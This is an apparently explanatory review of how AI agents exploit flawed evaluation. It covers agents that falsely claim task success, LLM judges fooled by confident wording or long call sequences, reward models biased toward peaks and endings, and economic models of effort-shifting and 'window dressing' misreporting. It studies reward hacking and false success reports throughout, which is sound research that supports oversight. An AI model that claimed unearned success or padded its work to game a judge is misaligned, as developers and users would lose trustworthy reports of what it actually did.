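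In a smaller experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs whose original message had explicitly admitted failure. Although the experiment was small, it is the best evidence that wording matters, because everything else in the runs stayed the same.

### Judging by the amount of activity

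A judge can be misled even if the agent writes no closing message. Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated personal apps, such as those for payments and music. These agents recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. They recorded "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record.

Three judges received the sequence of software calls from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the highest AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges took long, complex sequences as a sign of completion, even when the agent had only looked things up. Reminding the judges that lookups alone cannot complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's score from 0.394 to 0.537 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

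The AppWorld scores are harder to interpret than those from tau2-bench. All 200 runs had failed, and the judges had to say whether the agent completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time, with no reason to suspect the false successes more than the honest failures, so a score near 0.5 isn't a bad result in itself. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37, which mean it usually found the honest failures more suspicious.

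The amount of activity may not fully explain this. The false successes averaged more calls than the honest failures on the hardest tasks (51 against 34) but fewer on the easiest (23 against 37), where a judge that favoured activity should have been more suspicious of them.

### Simple detectors

Advani also trained simple statistical classifiers to detect false success. They count words and word pairs, or software calls for AppWorld, and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. On tasks not in their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. The AppWorld comparison with the judges favors the classifier, because it was trained to separate the two kinds of failure and the judges were asked a different question.

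The tau2-bench result is more useful in practice. If a company's staff could review only the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, the detector would direct them to 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. Half of the runs the detector flagged would be false alarms.

The detector learned from examples that confident phrases can be a warning sign, whereas the judges treated them as signs of success. Advani had used the same kind of phrase to define false success, which could have given the detector an unfair advantage. But a detector trained without the closing messages did almost as well. More seriously, the detector depends on the vocabulary of a particular business. Detectors trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.7. An agent trained to avoid detection might also learn to change its wording.

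### When somebody can check the result

Judges do better if they can examine the result itself. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of assessing 120 desktop runs. An LLM judge that picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence matched human verdicts on 95 runs, while a program that inspected the state of the software matched them on 113. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges that could use tools to investigate the environment outperformed judges that only read the record.

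Being able to check may affect the agent's behaviour as well as the judge's accuracy. In the airline and retail tasks in Advani's data, only the agent could change the records, and false successes made up 45 and 48 per cent of failures respectively. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, and they made up 3 per cent.

Advani doesn't claim that the customer's ability to check the result caused the difference. Telecoms was the only domain where the customer could check, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differed in other ways too. A better test would give agents the same tasks with and without a customer who could check.

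## How a reward model learns from unevenly weighted judgements

When an evaluator compares two runs, developers usually record only which one the evaluator preferred. To train a reward model that can score new work from thousands of these choices, they have to assume something about how the evaluator weighed the steps of each run. They usually assume that the evaluator added up the value of every step. If the evaluator actually judged by the best step or the ending, the reward model can fit the choice only by assigning the wrong value to some of the steps.

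### The usual preference model

Let $r(x)$ be the reward that the model gives to a step $x$, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sums of these rewards over runs A and B. The usual formula for the probability that the evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}} .$$

This formula, the logistic function, gives a probability of 0.5 when the sums are equal, 0.88 when A's sum is 2 higher, and almost 1 when A's sum is much higher. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

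The sum has no weights, so a step counts the same wherever it falls and however striking it is. The formula allows for random mistakes, which are most common when the two runs are close, but not for an evaluator who consistently favours strong endings. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found the plain sum in nearly all recent work on learning from preferences, and *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as still common.

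The sum's main attraction is that it supplies a reward for each step, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms need. Bewley and Lecue kept the sum for this reason in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, despite their doubts.

### Fitting the model to the two manuals

In the translation example, run A has ten chapters of quality 6, and run B has eight of quality 3 and two of quality 9. Suppose that the reward model can see the quality of each chapter, and that other comparisons have already taught it that chapters of quality 3 and 6 are worth 3 and 6. An evaluator who goes by the peak and the end now prefers run B. For the model to agree, B must have the larger sum:

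$$8\times 3+2\,r(9)>10\times 6 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(9)>18 .$$

A chapter of quality 9 must therefore be worth more than twice its true value. With the correct value of 9, run B would total 42 and run A 60, so the formula would give the evaluator's choice a probability of about 1 in 66 million. Training moves strongly away from values that make the data so improbable. The probability rises to 88 per cent at $r(9)=19$ and 98 per cent at $r(9)=20$.

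The problem doesn't depend on the values chosen for the weaker chapters. Rearranging the inequality gives

$$r(9)-r(6)>4\,[\,r(6)-r(3)\,],$$

so improving a chapter from 6 to 9 must earn more than four times as much as improving one from 3 to 6. The model will apply these inflated values to every run it scores, including runs that no evaluator has seen.

Further judgements from the same evaluator may not correct the error. If run B's two excellent chapters come first, its peak-end average drops to 6, the same as run A's, and the evaluator should choose each run about half the time. The reward model gives both orderings of run B the same sum, because a sum ignores order. Given equal numbers of the two comparisons, its best fit is a 75 per cent preference for B in both. This puts $r(9)$ at about 18.5, still roughly double the true value.

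### When the bias concerns position

Now suppose that the evaluator simply gives more weight to late chapters. A reward model that receives the step number as an input can learn this directly, by multiplying the quality of step $t$ by a weight $w_t$. It will prefer run B if

$$w_9+w_{10}>w_1+w_2+\dots+w_8 ,$$

which means that the last two chapters get more than half of the total weight instead of a fifth. A flat bonus for reaching chapter 9 wouldn't explain the preference, because both runs would receive it. The model has to learn that quality matters more near the end.

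*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests learning algorithms with a simulated evaluator that has this kind of bias. Its weights shrink by a tenth with each step back from the end of a clip, so $w_t=0.9^{H-t}$ for a clip of $H$ steps. The bias is mild over ten steps, where the last two get 29 per cent of the weight and the evaluator would still choose run A. Over 50 steps, the last ten would get about 65 per cent. The learning algorithms in the benchmark nevertheless assumed an unweighted sum.

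A reward model that isn't given the step number has to rely on some other feature that distinguishes the preferred runs. If good late work usually comes with a closing summary, the model may reward the summary, even when an agent writes one halfway through the task. Bewley and Lecue encountered a similar problem, which they call causal confusion, when they trained reward models on the preferences of 62 people. Their method spread the estimated quality of each run evenly over its steps.

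In one task, an agent had to cross a maze to reach food. Most of the recorded runs that got to the top third of the maze also reached the food, so it was impossible to tell from the preferences which of these mattered. The reward model gave high reward to the entire top third, and agents trained on it solved most of the maze but had no incentive to finish. In another task, most of the successful recordings showed a car driving straight ahead, and the trained agent sometimes drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind it.

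Bewley and Lecue blame these failures on unbalanced recordings, so the failures are evidence of how a reward model can credit the wrong steps, not of a peak-end effect. The researchers didn't compare their looped videos with videos shown once, so we don't know whether looping weakened that effect.

Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known reward models for language models treat the whole answer as a single step, so they don't add up scores for separate steps. Such a model can learn to give run A a 6 and run B a 9, as the peak-end evaluator does, without overvaluing excellent chapters elsewhere. It fits the judgements better than a model that adds up step scores, but it reproduces the evaluator's bias in full.

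### What people's choices depend on

Knox and colleagues tested whether people's preferences follow the plain sum of rewards. They taught participants to drive a delivery van around a grid, where each move cost money, coins earned some back, and reaching the destination earned $50. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

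The sum of the rewards didn't fully explain these preferences. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end (the rank correlation was at least 0.3). Knox and colleagues therefore proposed a model based on regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of perfect play. If $F(s)$ is the most reward that the van could still earn from position $s$, then in a task without chance events

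$$\text{regret}=F(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\text{summed reward}+F(s_{\text{end}})\big).$$

Regret predicted people's choices better than the sum did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. The regret model gave the choice people made a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the sum and 50 per cent for guessing, so both models leave a great deal unexplained.

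This attention to the end can be sensible. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the crash hasn't happened yet, but few people would prefer it. This justification no longer applies once a task is over. If two runs start from the same position and both finish, with no chance events, the regret model gives the same answer as the plain sum. An evaluator who prefers the worse of two finished manuals therefore can't justify that choice by what might happen next.

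With small sets of preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the plain sum model, but with large sets both models always did. However, the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the plain sum model, which had produced worse driving than random moves without it.

A model inspired by the peak-end rule doesn't necessarily fit people better. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour seemed to get steadily worse until the person stepped in. Another assumed that it rose to a peak and then dropped. The steady-decline model predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the peak-and-drop model. It also inferred the person's goal better, though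 the advantage was less clear. These people were reacting during the task, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence about ratings given afterwards.

### Reward models with memory

If evaluators' judgements depend on the order of events, one response is to give the reward model a memory. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses a type of neural network that carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so the reward for a step can depend on what came before it. The hidden state could represent a fact about the task, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, or something about the evaluator, such as a mood or a bias.

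The tasks were designed to require memory. In one, the agent lost a point for each step it spent in a treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gained a point per step there afterwards, but the reward model received only the agent's position. In another, the treasure was worthless until the agent had collected a key. On the key task, the average squared error in predicting a run's total reward was 7.76 for a model without memory and between 0.36 and 0.49 for the three models with memory.

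A program supplied all the labels in these experiments, and each label gave the total reward of one run instead of a preference between two. Early and colleagues swapped some of the labels at random. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent before their best model performed as badly as the memoryless model trained on clean labels. Random swaps are a poor substitute for a human bias because they don't all push the model in the same direction. Early and colleagues left tests with human labels to future work.

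*Preference Transformer* (2023) takes a related approach, in which the model learns how much weight each step had in the evaluator's choice. The model outperformed earlier preference models on navigation, walking and robotic manipulation tasks, and its weights identified events critical to people's decisions.

But a model that predicts evaluators more accurately can still be a worse guide to the value of the work. In the notation used for the two manuals, these methods estimate $w_t$, the weight of a step in the score, while developers want $c_t$, its share of the value. Developers could in principle use the learned weights to explain the judgements, then replace them with the right weights when computing the reward. But preferences alone can't provide the right weights, because an evaluator who overweights the last chapter and a reader who needs the last chapter most could make identical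 choices.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to steps that resemble what an expert did, so the weights don't come from the evaluator's judgements. This requires examples of expert work, and an expert-like step isn't always important.

### Training the evaluators instead

Developers can also try to make evaluators judge the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Displaying each clip's total reward moved people's choices towards the plain sum, much as showing voters total growth stopped them from overweighting the election year. But if developers could calculate the total, they wouldn't need to learn the reward from people.

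A more practical version taught people to add up the rewards, with worked examples and feedback. Each group had only ten people, but the training clearly shifted their choices towards the sum. The training also carried over to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards. Another test, with nine people per group, changed only the question, from which path people preferred to which had "better immediate outcomes". This had a smaller effect in the same direction.

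Better agreement with the model didn't always produce a better reward. On the original task, rewards learned from people trained to use the sum led to good driving less often than rewards learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that summed comparisons leave out. Knox and colleagues had earlier described one such gap, which arises when every comparison is between clips of equal length. Adding two points to the reward for every step then changes none of the comparisons, but it can turn a penalty of one point per step into a gain of one point, so that an agent earns more by never reaching its destination.

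On the spaceship task, the same training did improve the learned reward. But participants in all these experiments had learned exactly what each event was worth before judging anything. Evaluators of a long research report or a large code change have no known values to add up, so teaching them to sum would be much harder.

### A peak bias without a biased evaluator

An agent might learn to overvalue a peak even if every reward is correct. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step, while the peaked path gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and 0 at every other step. With later rewards discounted by 5 per cent per step, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81.

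The network's estimates depended on the trace setting, a number from 0 to 1 that controls how far back the algorithm passes credit for a reward. At settings between about 0.15 and 0.50, ordinary gradient descent rated the peaked path higher. This error disappeared with RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser that scales each adjustment according to the size of recent ones. Veselý and colleagues conclude that a large reward causes a large adjustment to parameters that both paths share. They suggest that the human peak-end effect may have a similar origin, and call adaptive optimisation theoretically necessary for rational value estimation.

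One pair of paths and a network with 16 hidden units are too little to support such broad conclusions. The researchers trained the network for 1,000 episodes and don't say how many times they repeated the experiment. A simpler explanation may be that the network barely learned about the later rewards. The training formula multiplies the error by the trace setting again at each successive step, so at a setting of 0.3, an error at the third step counts 0.09 times as much as one at the first, and an error at the tenth about 0.00002 times as much. Over the first four steps alone, the peaked path really is better, by 9.0 to 7.4.

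If this is correct, the network favoured early rewards rather than large ones, and moving the 10 to the eighth step should remove the effect. RMSprop would help in either case, because it enlarges very small adjustments and shrinks large ones. Developers already train most large models with adaptive optimisers, so the result gives little reason to expect this bias in current AI agents.

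## What optimising an unevenly weighted score does to behaviour

Once a reward model has learned an evaluator's uneven weights, an agent can raise its score by moving effort between steps. The value lost depends on how quality responds to effort. The model below, adapted from the economics of incentives, treats the agent as a worker who divides a fixed amount of effort between steps to get the highest score. Real training may stop short of that point, so the model describes the end point of optimisation rather than any particular agent's progress towards it.

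### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the agent has a total effort of $E$, which could be computation, time or the number of checks it makes. It spends $e_t$ on step $t$ and produces work of quality $\sqrt{e_t}$, so doubling the quality of a step takes four times the effort. Every step matters equally to the user, and $w_t$ is again the evaluator's weight on step $t$, although the weights no longer have to add up to 1. The true value and the score are

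$$V=\sum_t\sqrt{e_t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=\sum_t w_t\sqrt{e_t},\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_t e_t=E .$$

A little more effort on step $t$ raises the score at a rate of $w_t/(2\sqrt{e_t})$. At the best division this rate must be the same for every step, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving effort from a step with a low rate to one with a high rate. So $\sqrt{e_t}$ is proportional to $w_t$, and

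$$e_t=E\,\frac{w_t^2}{\sum_s w_s^2}.$$

A step with five times the weight of another gets 25 times the effort.

The true value would be highest, at $\sqrt{nE}$, if the agent spread its effort evenly. Dividing the value it actually produces by this maximum gives

$$\frac{V}{V_{\max}}=\frac{\sum_t w_t}{\sqrt{n\sum_t w_t^2}}=\frac{\text{mean}(w)}{\text{rms}(w)},$$

where rms, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared weight. The ratio is 1 when all the weights are equal and lower otherwise. Compared with even effort, the score rises by the inverse of the same ratio.

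In this example, an agent divides ten units of effort among ten steps, and the evaluator gives each of the first nine steps a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. The mean weight is 1.4 and the root mean square is 1.84, so moving from an even split to the one that maximises the score lowers the true value by 24 per cent and raises the score by 32 per cent. The table shows the stages in between.

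| Effort on each of steps 1–9 | Effort on step 10 | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 14.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.90 | 9.92 | 15.43 |
| 0.60 | 4.60 | 9.12 | 17.70 |
| 0.29 | 7.35 | 7.59 | 18.44 |

The first move raises the score by 10 per cent and lowers the value by less than 1 per cent, because all the steps start with the same quality and the last step gains almost as much as the others lose. The final move raises the score by only 4 per cent and lowers the remaining value by 17 per cent. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

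The ratio is also the cosine of the angle between the evaluator's weights and the true weights, treated as vectors with one component per step. Here the angle is about 41 degrees. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion and risk, and Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, credits Baker with showing that this angle captures how well a measure matches the employer's aims.

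*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) models a case where the agent also decides how hard to work and the employer sets the size of the bonus tied to the measure. When the angle is larger, the best bonus is smaller, so the agent puts in less effort and also directs it to the wrong places. With the weights above, Gibbons's formulas imply that the value of the work minus the cost of the effort falls by 42 per cent, even with the best possible bonus.

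Gibbons also explains why a measure can correlate strongly with value and still be a bad target. A company's profits and share price both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be closely correlated, but a bonus based on this year's profits gives managers no reason to consider the long run. The peak-end rule is also a bad target, even though it tracks the average of fairly even episodes.

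### Longer tasks and partly aligned agents

The result also holds without the square root. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that when effort is limited and every aspect of quality has diminishing returns, an agent produces less than the maximum value if its weights are out of proportion to the true ones. They call the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight the distortion index. In the ten-step example, the index is 1 for the first nine steps and 5 for the last, which correctly predicts that the agent will overinvest in the last step.

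In their model, the agent can also give some weight to the true value. If our agent's weights were halfway between the evaluator's and the user's, the last step would have a weight of 3 instead of 5, and the loss would shrink from 24 to 11 per cent. Developers can therefore reduce the damage by improving the agent's objective, even if they can't fix the score.

Wang and Huang also argue that the distortion must grow as agents get more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of things to evaluate grows faster than a normal evaluation budget. This faster growth follows from their assumptions. But they then take for granted that covering a smaller fraction of the work means more distortion, which their main theorem doesn't establish. In the square-root model, giving one step five times the weight of the others reduces the value by 24 per cent when there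 are ten steps but by only 7 per cent when there are 100, because that step is then a small part of the score.

The loss rises with the length of the task if the ending instead keeps the same share of the score. In the ten-step example that share is 5/14, or 36 per cent. If the last of 100 steps still gets 36 per cent, its weight is 55 times that of any other step, and the loss rises to 72 per cent. The peak-end rule also fixes the ending's share, at half of the rating, however long the episode is. An evaluator who neglects duration is therefore a greater problem on long tasks than one who overweights the last step by a fixed multiple.

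### When moving effort does no harm

If quality rises in direct proportion to effort, moving effort between steps leaves total quality unchanged. The agent would put all ten units into the last step and raise its score from 14 to 50, but the true value would still be 10. For example, an agent with 1,000 independent records to sort could sort nearly all of them just before the evaluator looks, and the user would still get the same number of sorted records.

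Diminishing returns make shifting harmful, but the harm isn't greatest where they are strongest. Let quality be $e_t^{\,a}$, where $a=1$ means no diminishing returns and a lower $a$ means stronger ones. The best effort is then proportional to $w_t^{1/(1-a)}$, and the same ten weights give these losses:

| $a$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of true value | 9% | 24% | 41% | 21% | 0% |

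Overweighting the last step does the most harm when returns to effort diminish at a moderate rate. If they diminish very quickly, the agent soon gains little from more work on the last step, so it leaves most of its effort where it was. If they hardly diminish, it moves nearly all its effort to the last step, but each unit moved does little harm.

Even without diminishing returns, shifting effort can do harm if the steps depend on one another. If an analysis is only as good as its weakest step, halving the effort spent on cleaning the data can halve the value of the whole analysis, however good the final charts are. Dependence can also protect the early work. If dirty data make the charts visibly worse, an agent scored on the charts has a reason to clean the data. Wang and Huang make a similar point about correlated aspects of quality, and note that the correlation reduces the distortion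 but doesn't remove it as long as some unscored work is only loosely connected to the scored work.

Finally, the agent may neglect damage that no step of the score records. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of factory workers who abuse shared machines because they are paid per item. If an hour of maintenance prevents the loss of two hours of production, moving that hour to production is a net loss, even though production rises in proportion to the time spent on it. A coding agent would make the same bad trade if it spent longer on its report instead of checking whether a command might delete the user's files.

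### Work that nobody can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom's article is the standard account of what happens when an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. Economists had mostly treated pay as a way to make people work harder, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that it also directs their attention. One of their examples is the argument over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The article also mentions a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

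Their most striking result concerns a builder renovating a house. The builder divides the time between working carefully and working fast, but only finishing by the agreed date can be measured. Without any careful work the renovation is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can ask for a sensible mixture. But if the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. The flat fee is therefore the best contract, even if the builder doesn't mind taking financial risks.

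This is more extreme than the square-root model, in which a step with a low weight still gets some effort because the first unit of work improves it so much. The builder's careful work has a weight of zero, and an hour of work takes the same effort whichever task it is spent on. The middle of an AI agent's trajectory is in the same position if the evaluator reads only the closing report and can learn nothing about the middle from it.

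Developers can't copy the flat fee, because an agent learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every trajectory. They can weaken the incentive by training less on the score. The table for the ten-step task showed that an agent can make the first part of the gain while losing very little value.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in how companies pay people. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profits. This fits the theory because a large sales bonus would give managers a reason to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. The comparison can't exclude other explanations, such as differences between people who buy a franchise and those who choose a salary.

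Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List challenged the basic prediction in 2012, arguing that paying for each item produced can signal that an employer is good at monitoring in general. Workers may then keep up the quality of tasks that don't affect their pay, according to Organizations and Markets' *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (2012). This effect depends on workers inferring something about their employer from how they are paid. A training algorithm can adjust an agent towards higher scores without the agent making any such inference, so developers shouldn't count on the same protection.

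### Scores based on the peak

So far, the evaluator's weights have been fixed in advance, but when the score depends on the best step, the weight goes to whichever step turns out best. With ten units of effort and the square-root rule, an agent scored only on its peak should put all its effort into one step. Its best step then has a quality of 3.16 instead of 1, but the total value drops from 10 to 3.16. Under the peak-end rule, the agent should choose the last step, which can be both the peak and the end.

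Peak scoring also rewards inconsistency. Suppose a steady policy translates every chapter of a ten-chapter manual at a quality of 6. An erratic policy has an average quality of 5, and its chapters vary independently around that average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

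$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best step}]\approx 5+1.54\times 2\approx 8.1 .$$

The steady policy produces a total of 60, while the erratic one produces 50 on average. An evaluator who goes by the peak still prefers the erratic policy, scoring it about 8.1 against 6 for the steady one. An evaluator who averages the peak and the end also prefers it, by 6.5 to 6. The erratic policy's advantage grows with the number of steps, and under the peak-end average it wins only on tasks of four or more steps.

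An agent can do better still by choosing when to take risks. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that make several attempts at a task and receive the score of the best one. In their example, a safe action almost always earns ½, while a risky one earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. With two attempts, the agent should first secure the ½ and then gamble, because a failed gamble can no longer lower its score. Ignoring the small chance that the safe action fails, its expected score is

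$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac34\times\tfrac12=0.625,$$

compared with 0.5 for playing safe twice. But the average quality of its two attempts is only 0.375, also compared with 0.5.

The same logic holds within a single task. *To the Max* (2024) explains that if the score is the highest reward anywhere in a trajectory, the best next action depends on the highest reward so far. An agent that has already written a chapter of quality 9 gains nothing from writing a 7, so it should either attempt something better than a 9 or stop trying. Fund managers may face a milder version of this incentive. Gibbons cites evidence that supposedly conservative mutual funds took extra risks because good performance attracted more new money than bad performance drove away.

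Training on the best result can also reinforce bad work directly. *RSPO* (2025) describes a "hitchhiking" problem when an algorithm gives every answer in a group the score of the best one. Poor answers become more likely simply because they appeared beside a good one. The paper is about separate answers to the same question, but careless steps can be reinforced in the same way when they share a trajectory with a brilliant one.

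However, results about repeated attempts don't always apply to steps. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems in at least one of eight attempts. Its best-of-eight success rate rose by 1.65 percentage points, while its average success rate on a single attempt fell by 2.40 points. The cause differs from that of the steady and erratic policies, though the result looks similar. On any one problem, a higher chance of success per attempt improves both measures. The conflict arises between problems, because the best-of-eight objective multiplies the influence of a problem with success rate $p$ by $8(1-p)^7$. This factor is 3.8 for a problem the model solves a tenth of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves nine times in ten, so training favoured the hard problems, and learning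 to solve them made the model worse at the easy ones.

### When misreporting pays

An agent can also spend effort on misreporting. Suppose each unit of this effort raises the apparent quality of the last step by $k$ and leaves its true quality unchanged. Thiele notes that Feltham and Xie used the term "window dressing" for this kind of action, which improves the measure but adds nothing to the firm's value.

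If $e_n$ is the real effort on the last step, a little more real work there raises its quality at a rate of $1/(2\sqrt{e_n})$. Misreporting therefore pays when

$$k>\frac{1}{2\sqrt{e_n}} .$$

With equal weights, the agent spends one unit of effort on each step, so misreporting is worthwhile only if $k$ is above 0.5. With a weight of 5 on the last step, the agent already puts 7.35 units of real effort there and would gain little from adding more, so the threshold drops to 0.18. Shifting effort to the heavily weighted step therefore makes misreporting more attractive, because it uses up the easy improvements there.

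At $k=0.25$, which lies between the two thresholds, the agent doesn't misreport at all under equal weights. Under the uneven weights it spends 4 units on real work in the last step, 0.16 on each of the others, and 4.56 on appearances. Its score rises only from 18.4 to 19.3, but the true value falls from 7.6 to 5.6, which is 44 per cent below the maximum. The agent would stop misreporting if the expected penalty exceeded about a third of a point per unit of misreporting, so even a small chance of detection could be enough if the penalty is large.

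More capable agents may find misreporting more attractive. If the agent has four times as much effort to spend, the quality of its real work doubles and the threshold for $k$ halves. At $k=0.25$, it would then be at the threshold for misreporting even under equal weights. Wang and Huang conjecture that there is a general capability threshold beyond which agents start to degrade the evaluation itself, because the returns to real work have fallen so far. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this. The argument also assumes that misreporting doesn't have diminishing returns and that evaluators don't become harder to fool.

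In *Dynamic Information Manipulation Game* (2023), a manipulator with a limited amount of distortion tries to mislead someone who makes a decision after several stages. If distortion carries no penalty, the manipulator should save all of it for the last stage. If large distortions carry a disproportionate penalty, spreading the distortion out is better. An evaluator who looks only for a sudden improvement at the end could therefore miss an agent that started exaggerating earlier.

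### Why discounting impressive endings doesn't remove the incentive

A natural objection is that evaluators who know agents polish their endings can mark every impressive ending down, so agents should have no reason to polish them. Economists made the same argument about company profits, reasoning that since investors know managers like to report high profits, managers can't systematically fool them and won't try.

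Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the second half of this argument doesn't follow from the first. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by neglecting customers or charging prices that drive them away. Investors can't see this directly, but they understand the incentive perfectly. Managers inflate profits even though investors work out by how much, subtract that amount and value the company correctly.

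They do so because investors subtract the amount they expect, whatever a particular manager does. An extra dollar of reported profit still looks like an extra dollar of genuine profit, and since high profits tend to last, it raises investors' forecasts for later years and with them the share price. Suppose managers will sell a fraction $\pi$ of their shares at today's price, investors discount future profits at a rate $r$, and an extra dollar of profit this year raises the forecast for every later year by $\alpha$ dollars. Managers then inflate profits until the next dollar would cost the company

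$$\frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha}{r}\right)$$

dollars next year. With $r=0.1$, $\pi=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this is $1.83. Managers who cared only about the long run would stop at $1.10. The amount that investors subtract doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Everyone would be better off if managers reported profits honestly and investors believed them. But if investors believed the figures, each manager would gain by inflating them. If investors expect inflated figures, they discount an honest manager's figures too, and the company looks worse than it is. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

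The evaluator of the ten-step task is in a similar position. Suppose it knows that agents raise the quality of the last step from 1 to 2.71, so it subtracts 1.71 from that step's quality before applying the weight of 5. An agent that shifts effort to the last step now scores 9.9 instead of 18.4, and one that spreads its effort evenly scores 5.4 instead of 14. The gap between them is the same as before. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already subtract an average or expected reward from each score, because this makes training more stable without changing which behaviour it favours.

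If the evaluator reduces the weight of the last step from 5 to 1, the agent has no reason to favour that step. Stein's investors can't reduce the weight they give this year's profit without making worse forecasts, because it helps to predict later profits. An evaluator who sees all ten steps doesn't have this problem, but one who sees only the last step has to use it as evidence about the other nine. The better the last step usually predicts the others, the more an agent gains by improving it.

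Stein's model therefore predicts that managers will inflate current results less when those results are a poor guide to the company's future. For example, a young biotechnology company with no product yet can report losses without alarming investors. The model also predicts that managers will protect spending that investors can easily see, such as a new factory, and cut spending that is hard to distinguish from ordinary costs. This makes the theory difficult to test, because the cuts it predicts are the hardest to see in company accounts.

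Stein gives the suggestive example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in small technology firms whose losses didn't reduce its reported profits. In 1985 a new accounting standard required it to include those losses. Its investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then partly recovered to $6.1 million in 1987. Spending on its own research, which had always counted against profits, continued to grow. Analog may have had other reasons to invest less, but the timing is consistent with it caring how the spending would look.

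## Evidence from trained AI agents

To calculate what an agent gains by shifting effort or misreporting, we need to know how the evaluator's weights differ from the true ones. Developers rarely know this about a real AI judge, because it can have many biases at once and nobody has a perfect measure of quality to compare its scores with. A rising score could come from better work or from gaming, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the bias themselves.

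### A bonus for self-praise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL for this purpose. An AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that question, and gives it a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for a feature that the researchers have chosen. The score used in training is

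$$\text{training score}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,b ,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The training score is a proxy score, because it stands in for quality during training. The clean score is a reference score, a more trustworthy score of the same work that serves only as a check. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

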